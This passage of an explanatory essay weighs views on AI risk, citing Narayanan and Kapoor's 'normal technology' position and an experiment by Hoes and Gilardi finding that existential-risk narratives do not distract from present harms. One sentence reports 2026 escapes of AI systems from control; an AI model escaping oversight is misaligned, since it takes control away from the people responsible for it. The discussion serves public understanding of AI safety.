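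Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for describing AI as a "normal technology", think people overstate both fears. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they consider catastrophic misalignment especially speculative. They would counter misuse mostly by strengthening defenses outside the model, such as protection against cyberattacks and pandemics. The events of 2026 have made it harder to call loss of control speculative, although none of the escapes caused a catastrophe. The defenses they prefer would also help somewhat against a misaligned model, since it would face the same obstacles as a terrorist.

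Many people who find the catastrophic fears exaggerated also complain that they distract from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. People who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about current problems. Concern about one AI danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another, at least among the public. The same may be true of misuse and misalignment, but companies and regulators still have to decide what their limited numbers of safety researchers and inspectors work on.
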